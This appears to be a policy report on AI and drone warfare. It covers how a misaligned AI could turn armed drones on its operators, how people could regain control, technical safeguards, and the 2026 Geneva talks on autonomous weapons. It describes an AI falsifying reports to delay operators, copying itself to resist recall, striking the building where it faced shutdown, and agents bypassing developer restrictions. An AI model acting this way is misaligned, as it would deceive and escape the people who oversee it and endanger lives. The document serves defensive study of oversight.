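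An AI would find it harder to keep fighting once people began to respond. It would need reliable reports from the battlefield, a radio network that could handle the traffic, and plans for drones that failed or lost contact. Swarms in combat have rarely involved more than eight drones. An opinion column in Firstpost, an Indian news outlet, notes that the behaviour of decentralised swarms is not fully predictable and that simulations still differ greatly from reality. The column uses this to urge caution by armies, but the same uncertainty would affect a misaligned AI. An army can reduce that uncertainty by practising with real drones, whereas an AI that practised an attack on its own side would reveal its intentions.

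If commanders spend years training an AI system to direct thousands of drones against an enemy, the system will need few new skills to direct them against its own side. This supports Khursheed and Turner's argument about military adoption. It also means the coordination premise will become easier to satisfy as swarms improve, even if nobody works on anything related to takeover.

Carlsmith suggests that copies of the same AI could have an advantage over human staff because they might share information faster and have no rivalries. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack are some evidence that large numbers can work together without a person organising them. But they were working on computers, where messages arrive almost at once and a failed attempt usually does little damage, whereas drones run out of battery and are lost when they crash.

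Other AI systems might also oppose a takeover. A reader of the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* objected that a takeover would fail if well-behaved systems stopped the misaligned one, or if people kept control of dangerous machinery. Other systems are less likely to stop it if an army uses copies of one model both to command its drones and to monitor them, since the copies may share the same fault.

Even a poorly coordinated attack could matter. If a few dozen drones crossed a border and struck another country's radars, that country's government might respond before it learned that no person had ordered the strike. The AI would not need to win anything or keep control for more than an hour. Provoking such a response is the most plausible way for a misaligned system with limited skills to cause a disaster with drones, as long as it had command of some that were already armed.

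### Regaining control

The easiest way to stop a small attack drone is to wait for its battery to run out, which takes less than half an hour. An army could also stop launching new drones, jam the radio links or shut down the computers that run the AI. Carlsmith calls such responses "correction" and thinks some would be easy, such as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and switches it off. An AI that had copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove.

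An AI on a distant server could not redirect a drone that has no control link, such as a late-model V2U. The greater danger would be drones that still accepted commands from the command system after people had lost access to it, for example because a misaligned AI had changed the passwords or keys. People would then need a way to stop the drones without going through that system.

People also have to notice the problem. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A drone attack would be over in far less time. Soldiers notice an explosion much sooner than a company notices an intruder in its computers, but they might blame the enemy.

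An AI could delay its operators by giving them false information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators records of correct security checks while its actual decisions tend towards a launch. Similar sabotage has happened without AI. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while control room screens showed normal readings. An army could protect itself by checking the AI's reports against radar or by phoning a crew, since the AI would then have to falsify all of these sources at once.

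*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and argues that it could become technically impossible to recall an advanced AI from military use if the AI had secured itself with backup copies or its own defences. The paper does not test this claim. Uuk and colleagues found only two suitable studies of whether models can copy themselves and keep running, and their findings conflicted. A copy would also need powerful computers and electricity that someone would have to pay for.

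Design decisions made years earlier may limit people's ability to stop an attack by their own drones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army has fielded a system. If the designers did not include a separate way to stop the drones, a commander could hardly add one during an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that people who do not know why an AI recommended a strike cannot meaningfully authorise it. They would also struggle to recognise which of its recommendations were part of an attack on them.

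Smaller incidents, which Carlsmith calls "warning shots", could give people time to prepare. The intrusions of 2026 closely fit his description, which includes breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. After an agent got round restrictions on internet access in September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

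Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. Developers may correct the visible behaviour and leave the cause untouched. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems may also cause fewer incidents because they are better at predicting what people will notice, so a drop in incidents could be a bad sign. And some governments or companies may continue despite the warnings. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments have still not solved climate change.

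If an AI system launched a drone attack with today's equipment, people would probably regain control within hours, because the drones would run out of power and the crews would stop helping. Regaining control would be less likely if armies kept large numbers of armed vehicles ready to launch without crews. If even a brief attack today started a war, people might regain control of the drones but not of the other country's response.

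### Whether an AI would have easier means

An AI that could turn drones against its operators might not need the drones. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which an AI first takes over the systems that run society and shows people false information on their screens. Humanity has already lost control by the time the AI uses military drones to kill people, and the paper says a biological virus would also work.

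An AI could also start with methods other than drones. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes military hacking agents as the neglected danger, and notes that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm from weapons platforms. A hacking agent needs no explosives or crews, and a copy costs little compared with a drone. Carlsmith adds that an AI might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. Both methods avoid the main obstacle to using drones, which is that people have to prepare them.

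The objection is strong against the idea that drones would be the main route to a global takeover, but less convincing about an AI that already commands drones. The easier means would often require more skill than such a system would have. It might be poor at hacking and know nothing about viruses, and it would use the drones it had. It could also use them for a limited purpose, such as destroying the building where people were about to shut it down.

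Carlsmith's later post suggests another reason to take drones seriously, even if they are not an AI's best route to power. An AI with many possible routes can get around an obstacle on any one of them, whereas people can concentrate on blocking the routes if there are only a few. Keeping a system away from armed drones would remove a route that armies are now opening themselves, though it would not make the system safe.

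### Losing control without an AI gaining it

People could also lose control of their drones without any AI system taking it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control when a system disrupts their plans, even if the system has no plans of its own. According to the paper, AI far below superintelligence can cause this.

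They say that control has four requirements, and a drone force could fail to meet any of them:

- People must be able to set goals and change them. A government could encode a rule to strike anything that crosses a line, then find that it could not change the rule quickly enough in a crisis.
- The system must sense what is happening, decide and act in a continuous loop. False positions on a command map would break this loop even if every drone flew perfectly.
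- It must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Four reviewers cannot properly check 5,000 targets a day.
- Its parts must work towards compatible goals. One program might save batteries by bringing drones home while another relied on them to guard a convoy.

None of these failures requires a misaligned AI, and several could happen with software that has no aims. They also vary in seriousness. A commander may lose control of one mission but still control the war, and a government can lose control of a war and still govern the country.

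*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario. Armies use drones because they save soldiers' lives, and gradually leave almost all control of them to AI, until tens of millions of drones guard the borders. During negotiations, leaders try to look tough by tightening their defence rules and programming them directly into the drones. Fighting then escalates rapidly because every drone follows the rules its government gave it. The numbers are far beyond anything that exists, but leaders already make public threats they would rather not carry out, and for now people can still decide not to carry them out.

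Paul Scharre worries that two automated forces could react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says it will take decades for the speed of war to outpace human thought, a point he calls a "battlefield singularity". Incentives for speed would eventually push people out of the decisions. Air defences could reach this point much earlier than other parts of an army.

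This kind of loss can happen while people still formally approve each decision. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that a person's position relative to a decision matters less than how, and to what extent, people control the whole process. An officer who approves a strike every few seconds is part of the process but has little control over it. The review by Uuk and colleagues leaves out losses that occur when people delegate decisions that become too complex to oversee, so its cautious verdict applies only to AI systems that seek power.

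## Safeguards and rules

Armies need several safeguards because each one protects against different failures. Encryption can keep a hacker out of a drone's control link, but not an AI system that already has a valid login. A limit on flying time stops a lost drone from wandering for hours, but it does not help if a commander marks the wrong building. Each safeguard also costs money, slows operations or makes the weapon less reliable. Governments have written some of these safeguards into rules, but mostly to govern attacks, and have paid less attention to who might take control of the weapon.

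### Which safeguard addresses which failure

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | False commands from outsiders | Jamming, or misuse by someone with a valid key |
| Signed updates | Software that an outsider has changed | Bad code that the supplier signs itself |
| Manual arming | Mass launch from a captured command system | Diversion of a drone already in flight |
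| Limits on area and time | Attacks far from the battle or long after the order | Mistakes inside the limits |
| Authority that expires | Drones that keep fighting after people lose contact | Attacks before the authority runs out |
| Independent means of stopping | Command software under the control of an attacker or an AI system | Attacks by drones that cannot receive the signal |
| Varied suppliers | One fault or update that affects the whole fleet | Faults in a part that all the suppliers use |

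The sender authenticates a command by attaching a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the message if the codes differ. The message also needs a timestamp or a running number. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to land and send it again the next day. The MAVLink message format supports such signatures, but the owner has to switch them on.

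A signature proves who sent a command, but the server must also check whether the sender is allowed to give it, as the DJI robot vacuums showed. This matters most for AI agents, because an agent deployed by an army holds a valid key. An agent that plans reconnaissance flights for 20 drones does not need permission to release a weapon or to direct 2,000 drones. If the server enforces those limits, an agent that goes wrong can misuse only the drones and functions it was meant to have. The agent must not be able to change the limits, since agents in 2026 got round several restrictions set by their developers.

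Signed updates work in a similar way. The supplier signs new software, and the drone installs only software with a valid signature. This fails if someone breaks into the supplier's systems. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the American software company SolarWinds hid their code in an update before the company signed it, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Mistakes can spread just as widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An army can reduce both risks by testing each update, adding its own signature and installing it on a few drones first. The drones should also reject older versions, which would bring back flaws that later updates had fixed.

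When crews must arm weapons by hand, an attacker who takes over the command software can launch only those already armed. If an army owns 10,000 drones and its crews have armed 50, the attacker can launch at most 50. This limit disappears if machines load the drones and keep them ready in automatic boxes. A physical switch that only a person can close would preserve part of the benefit.

Limits on area and time confine the harm a mistake can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva experts' draft of December 2025, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. A drone checks an area limit against its estimated position, so a false satellite signal can shift the boundary, but it can check a time limit against its own clock, without any outside signal. A time limit also restricts distance, so a drone that flies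 at 180 kilometres an hour and must disarm after 20 minutes cannot attack anything more than about 60 kilometres from its launch point, even if its receiver gives a false position.

An army can make a drone's authority to attack expire a set time after launch or after the last valid permission. With the second method, each new permission restarts the clock. Rules for mines have long used similar limits. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Both rules cover weapons that cannot receive orders, so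 the weapons need a built-in way to become harmless.

Expiring permissions protect people only if a person grants each one. If command software renews them automatically, a misaligned AI in that software can renew them indefinitely. The expiry timer should also run on a separate chip, where the drone's main computer cannot reset it.

A drone force could have a stop channel that is independent of its command software, with its own transmitter and keys. Safety officers at American test ranges use a similar system to destroy missiles that go off course, sending the command to a receiver separate from the missile's guidance system. If a misaligned AI changed the passwords on the command system, the people running the stop channel could still stop the drones, but they would need information from outside the command system to know when to do so. An enemy who stole the channel's keys could ground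 the army's drones during a battle. Giving each unit a different key would limit that loss, and the enemy could not use a stolen key to steer a drone because the channel would carry only the "stop" command.

Buying from several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one has a fault, but each fault does less damage. Suppose each supplier has a 2 percent chance each year of shipping a malicious update. An army with one supplier has a 2 percent chance of losing every drone. With five independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 percent, but each provides only a fifth of the fleet. The chance of losing more than half the drones falls to about 1 in 13,000. These figures don't hold if the suppliers use the same autopilot, camera model or chip, or if all the drones take orders from the same command software.

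Armies decide on most of these safeguards when they buy a weapon. According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examines procurement as the phase when armies specify how people will interact with the machine, carry out legal reviews and check that it works as intended. An army that doesn't ask for a separate stop receiver at this stage will find it expensive to add one to a million drones later.

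### The recall trade-off

A control link lets people call a drone back, but an enemy can jam the link or, if its protection fails, use it to take control of the drone. A drone without a link resists both attacks, but nobody can recall it. Whether the link is worth having depends on how likely people are to need it and on what the drone does when it loses the signal.

Suppose that in any hour there is a 1 percent chance that something happens that should cancel the attack, such as a ceasefire, the arrival of civilians or the discovery that the order was false. If *r* is this hourly chance and *t* the number of hours without contact, the chance that a reason to cancel arises while nobody can act on it is

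1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

The 1 percent is an invented figure, but the formula shows how much the time without contact matters.

| Vehicle | Longest time without recall | Chance that a reason to cancel arises |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone with terminal guidance | 18 seconds | 1 in 20,000 |
| Shahed without a link | 10 hours | About 1 in 10 |
| Large submarine that checks for orders every 12 hours | 12 hours | About 1 in 9 |
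| Large submarine without contact for a month | 30 days | Almost certain |

#### A remotely piloted drone

A remotely piloted drone can't be steered without its link, so the army can only choose what the drone does when the link fails. For a Reaper, which carries missiles for up to a day at a time, the safest fallback is to lock its weapons and fly home on a stored route. An enemy who jams the link then prevents a strike but does not gain a weapon. The army loses missions this way, and sometimes aircraft, as some Reaper crashes in the Iran war suggest.

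A small attack drone with terminal guidance continues its attack if the link fails over the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers that distance in 18 seconds, so the situation has little time to change. Jamming brought down the drone in almost a third of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew. The army gains more than it loses by giving up the ability to recall the drone during those seconds, provided that the software stays on the target the pilot selected.

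#### A self-guided attack drone

A Shahed drone flies for up to ten hours towards coordinates loaded before launch. If civilians move into the target building in the meantime, neither the drone nor its crew can respond. A V2U drone, which selects targets from its own camera images, has newer information than its crew had at launch but may misread it. Its software could reject a vehicle with a visible red cross, but it could not detect a ceasefire.

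One compromise is a receiver that accepts only one command, an authenticated order to abort. It never transmits, so it doesn't reveal the drone's position, and it cannot accept a new target. If each drone has its own code, a stolen code can cancel only one attack. But jamming can still block the command.

An enemy under attack benefits from a recall, but he will often block it anyway because he jams every drone he detects without knowing what orders it might receive. Someone who has turned the drones against their owner, such as a hacker or a disloyal officer, would have reason to block a recall deliberately, and so would a misaligned AI. An abort command could fail in any of these cases, so the drone would also need an authorization to attack that expires unless renewed.

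Permission to attack that expires unless renewed makes a drone easier to defeat, because an enemy can end the mission by jamming the renewals. An army at war is unlikely to accept that over enemy territory, but it might over its own, where its transmitters are close and its own people are at risk. A drone could need frequent renewals until it crossed the front, then fly on under a fixed deadline, and disarm if it turned back without permission. Because this rule depends on the drone's position, defenders could make the drone disarm by sending it a false position on its home side of the front.

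#### A submarine

Large uncrewed submarines are the hardest vehicles to reach, and they are also the most likely to need new orders because their missions last weeks or months. A submarine could raise an antenna at set times to check for them. If it checked every 12 hours while moving at walking pace, it would travel at most about 65 kilometres between checks. The Orca already has to come up for air to recharge its batteries, so checking at those times would add little risk of detection.

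Unlike an aircraft with a few minutes of battery left, a submarine can also wait for orders. If it finds no valid order at the surface, it can go back down and try again later, because holding its depth takes almost no energy. Its owner can therefore forbid it to lay mines or fire without a fresh order. An enemy who jammed communications at the surface could then delay the mission but could not cause an attack, and would also have to guess where the submarine would surface. However, a submarine meant to act after its headquarters had been destroyed would never receive permission, so a government that wanted it for that purpose would have to give up the ability to recall it.

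### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the American directive requires several of these safeguards, in addition to the approvals and "appropriate levels of human judgment". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get its operator's input before continuing. Its controls must show operators clearly what it is doing and let them switch its functions on and off. Developers must test it under realistic conditions and again after significant changes, including those from machine learning.

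The directive also partly covers capture. It requires designers to protect systems against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do. The causes of failure in its glossary include jamming, spoofing, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a communications link to an operator, a recall command or a separate way to stop the weapon. A weapon like the later versions of the V2U drone could satisfy the directive if it had a time limit and passed its tests and reviews. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review by senior officials, although lawyers must still examine the weapon. The safeguards also depend on testing, and the Pentagon cut its testing office sharply in 2025.

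The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. The White House ordered a rewrite in June 2026. Until the Pentagon publishes one, the 2023 text is the only public guide to the American rules.

### What the law of war already requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war applies to them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties fall on states and people, so a government cannot blame the software for an unlawful strike.

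Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An army cannot do this if its drone flies for ten hours without a communications link. This alone does not make the drone unlawful, because nobody can call back an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or so, and the longer a weapon flies, the harder it is for commanders to argue that the information they had at launch was enough.

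Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would break the law. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the Red Cross regards the duty to cancel as binding on all states.

The law is less clear about drones that an enemy or an AI has taken over. An army may seize and use enemy weapons, but it may not attack while displaying the enemy's insignia, which a drone captured in flight would still carry. If a misaligned AI directed an army's own drones against civilians, courts would have to decide whether the attack counted as an act of the state. Convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, and an officer who lost control of his drones might have had neither. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against an officer who knew the system was faulty and launched the drones anyway.

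### The outcome in Geneva

The seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

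The mandate uses the verb "elaborate", but supporters of a treaty had wanted "negotiate". The Associated Press reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking it.

The need for consensus had already weakened the experts' text. In September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria,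 Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. A week later, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

Several figures for the number of states that want binding rules appeared during the year. They measure different things.

| Number of states | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 42 parties to the convention | Negotiations based on the experts' draft, in a joint paper of November 2025 | Brazil and partners |
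| Over 70, including 66 parties | Readiness to negotiate on that draft, by August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 98 | A binding instrument, halfway through the review conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| 130 | A binding instrument, at any time up to August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 163 | A UN resolution of October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument | Red Cross statement, in A News |

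The first figure comes from a 2025 *Working paper* by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, and the middle three come from an international campaign for a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure for the conference. The largest number is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because a state can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" and still prefer one that is not legally binding.

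Supporters could try to avoid the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots notes in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). A majority is 65 parties, and the campaign counts 66 as ready to negotiate. But being ready to negotiate on a draft is a weaker commitment than forcing a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also provides for states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority could call the conference but might not be able to adopt a protocol there.

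Another possibility is a separate treaty. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated such treaties in 1997 and 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty like this can still discourage other states from making or using the weapon. But members may leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the mine ban treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

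### Why governments disagree

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, though their reasons differ in detail, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint. At a preparatory meeting in September, the American delegate told the United Nations that experts still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a state should review a modified weapon. He proposed specialised subgroups, longer mandates and voluntary exchanges of national practice. These are reasonable ways to improve how the law is applied, but they do not commit any government to limits on the weapons.

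Russia's delegate went further and said he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. He argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, which could be true, but armies rarely publish the error rates needed to test it. He also argued that each state should choose its own form of human control, which would let a state call almost any arrangement human control. Russia wants the subject to stay within this convention, where its objection alone can block a treaty.

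Israel has argued in earlier Geneva sessions that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that states should judge each weapon individually. It also says that their greater precision could spare civilians. Israeli companies sell weapons, such as the Harpy, that a treaty would restrict, so Israel would give up more than most of the treaty's supporters would.

Other governments share parts of this view. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, said for the record that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising a technology and against separate sets of rules in other forums, because states face different threats.

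The states that want a treaty respond that general duties leave too much to national interpretation. Austria said at the September meeting that differing national approaches could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining questions. Some also see a gap in accountability, because the law binds people and governments while a machine makes the choice. The 42 states in the joint paper, including France and Germany, thought the draft was already good enough to negotiate from. Not every supporter insisted on immediate negotiations, though, and France said it would accept a mandate that could win consensus.

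Another argument for a treaty is that weapons spread. The UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals, A News reports. A ban could reduce how many such weapons states make and pass on, but it could not stop a group from writing its own software, as the DronDoc developers did. Verification would also be difficult because a software change can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. Inspectors would need the drone's programs and mission records, which armies keep secret.

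The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has two main reasons for wanting rules beyond existing law, the first of which concerns weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. They might attack soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Police forces might also adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort. The ICRC proposes banning weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that follows the definition in the mine ban treaty.

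The second reason is that the status of a target can change. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon, while a tank stays a military object. The Red Cross's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature would remove many of the cases in which an army most needs to recall a weapon. Armies could not, however, use autonomous weapons to attack a bridge or a warehouse that an enemy was using. The limit also depends on software that can tell a tank from a tractor, or a working tank from a wreck with medics beside it.

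### Capture and AI command in the experts' text

The draft of December 2025 contains no provision on hacking, jamming, stolen keys or capture, but some of its measures would still help. It calls on states to keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit where and how long they operate, and make sure that people can deactivate them in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone with a self-destruct timer and no communications link would meet the last measure, so the draft does not require recall.

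The provision in the draft closest to AI command is a measure on mission parameters, the instructions that determine where a weapon goes and what it attacks. The weapon should not be able to change them significantly without human intervention. Whether this would restrain an AI agent in a headquarters depends on whether the agent counts as part of the weapon. If it does, it could not change the drones' targets by itself. The measure would not cover a separate planning tool or an agent that broke in from outside. Having a person approve every change with a click might satisfy the measure whether or not the agent counts as part of the weapon.

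This measure seems to have been weakened or dropped before the experts adopted their report. On the last afternoon, 4 September, Türkiye's delegate told the United Nations session that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters authorised by a person. At the preparatory meeting the following week, France said the report lacked several elements, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters. Without those reviews, a state could approve a drone once and then change its targeting model in an update.

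Neither the chair's summary of the report nor the delegations' comments mention protection against capture. Armenia said on 3 September that it would have welcomed a passage on the risk that autonomous weapons are sold or diverted to others. The United Nations' disarmament research institute had warned nine years earlier that cyber operations and autonomous weapons could together create new vulnerabilities (UNIDIR, 2017).

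The same convention's parties already endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019, one of which calls on states that develop or acquire these weapons to consider the risks of hacking, false data, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. The experts now have two years in which they could restore that principle and turn it into specific measures, such as authenticated commands and a separate way to stop the weapon. A rule on AI agents that command drones would be harder to write, because none of the 11 principles deals with a weapon whose operator is a machine.
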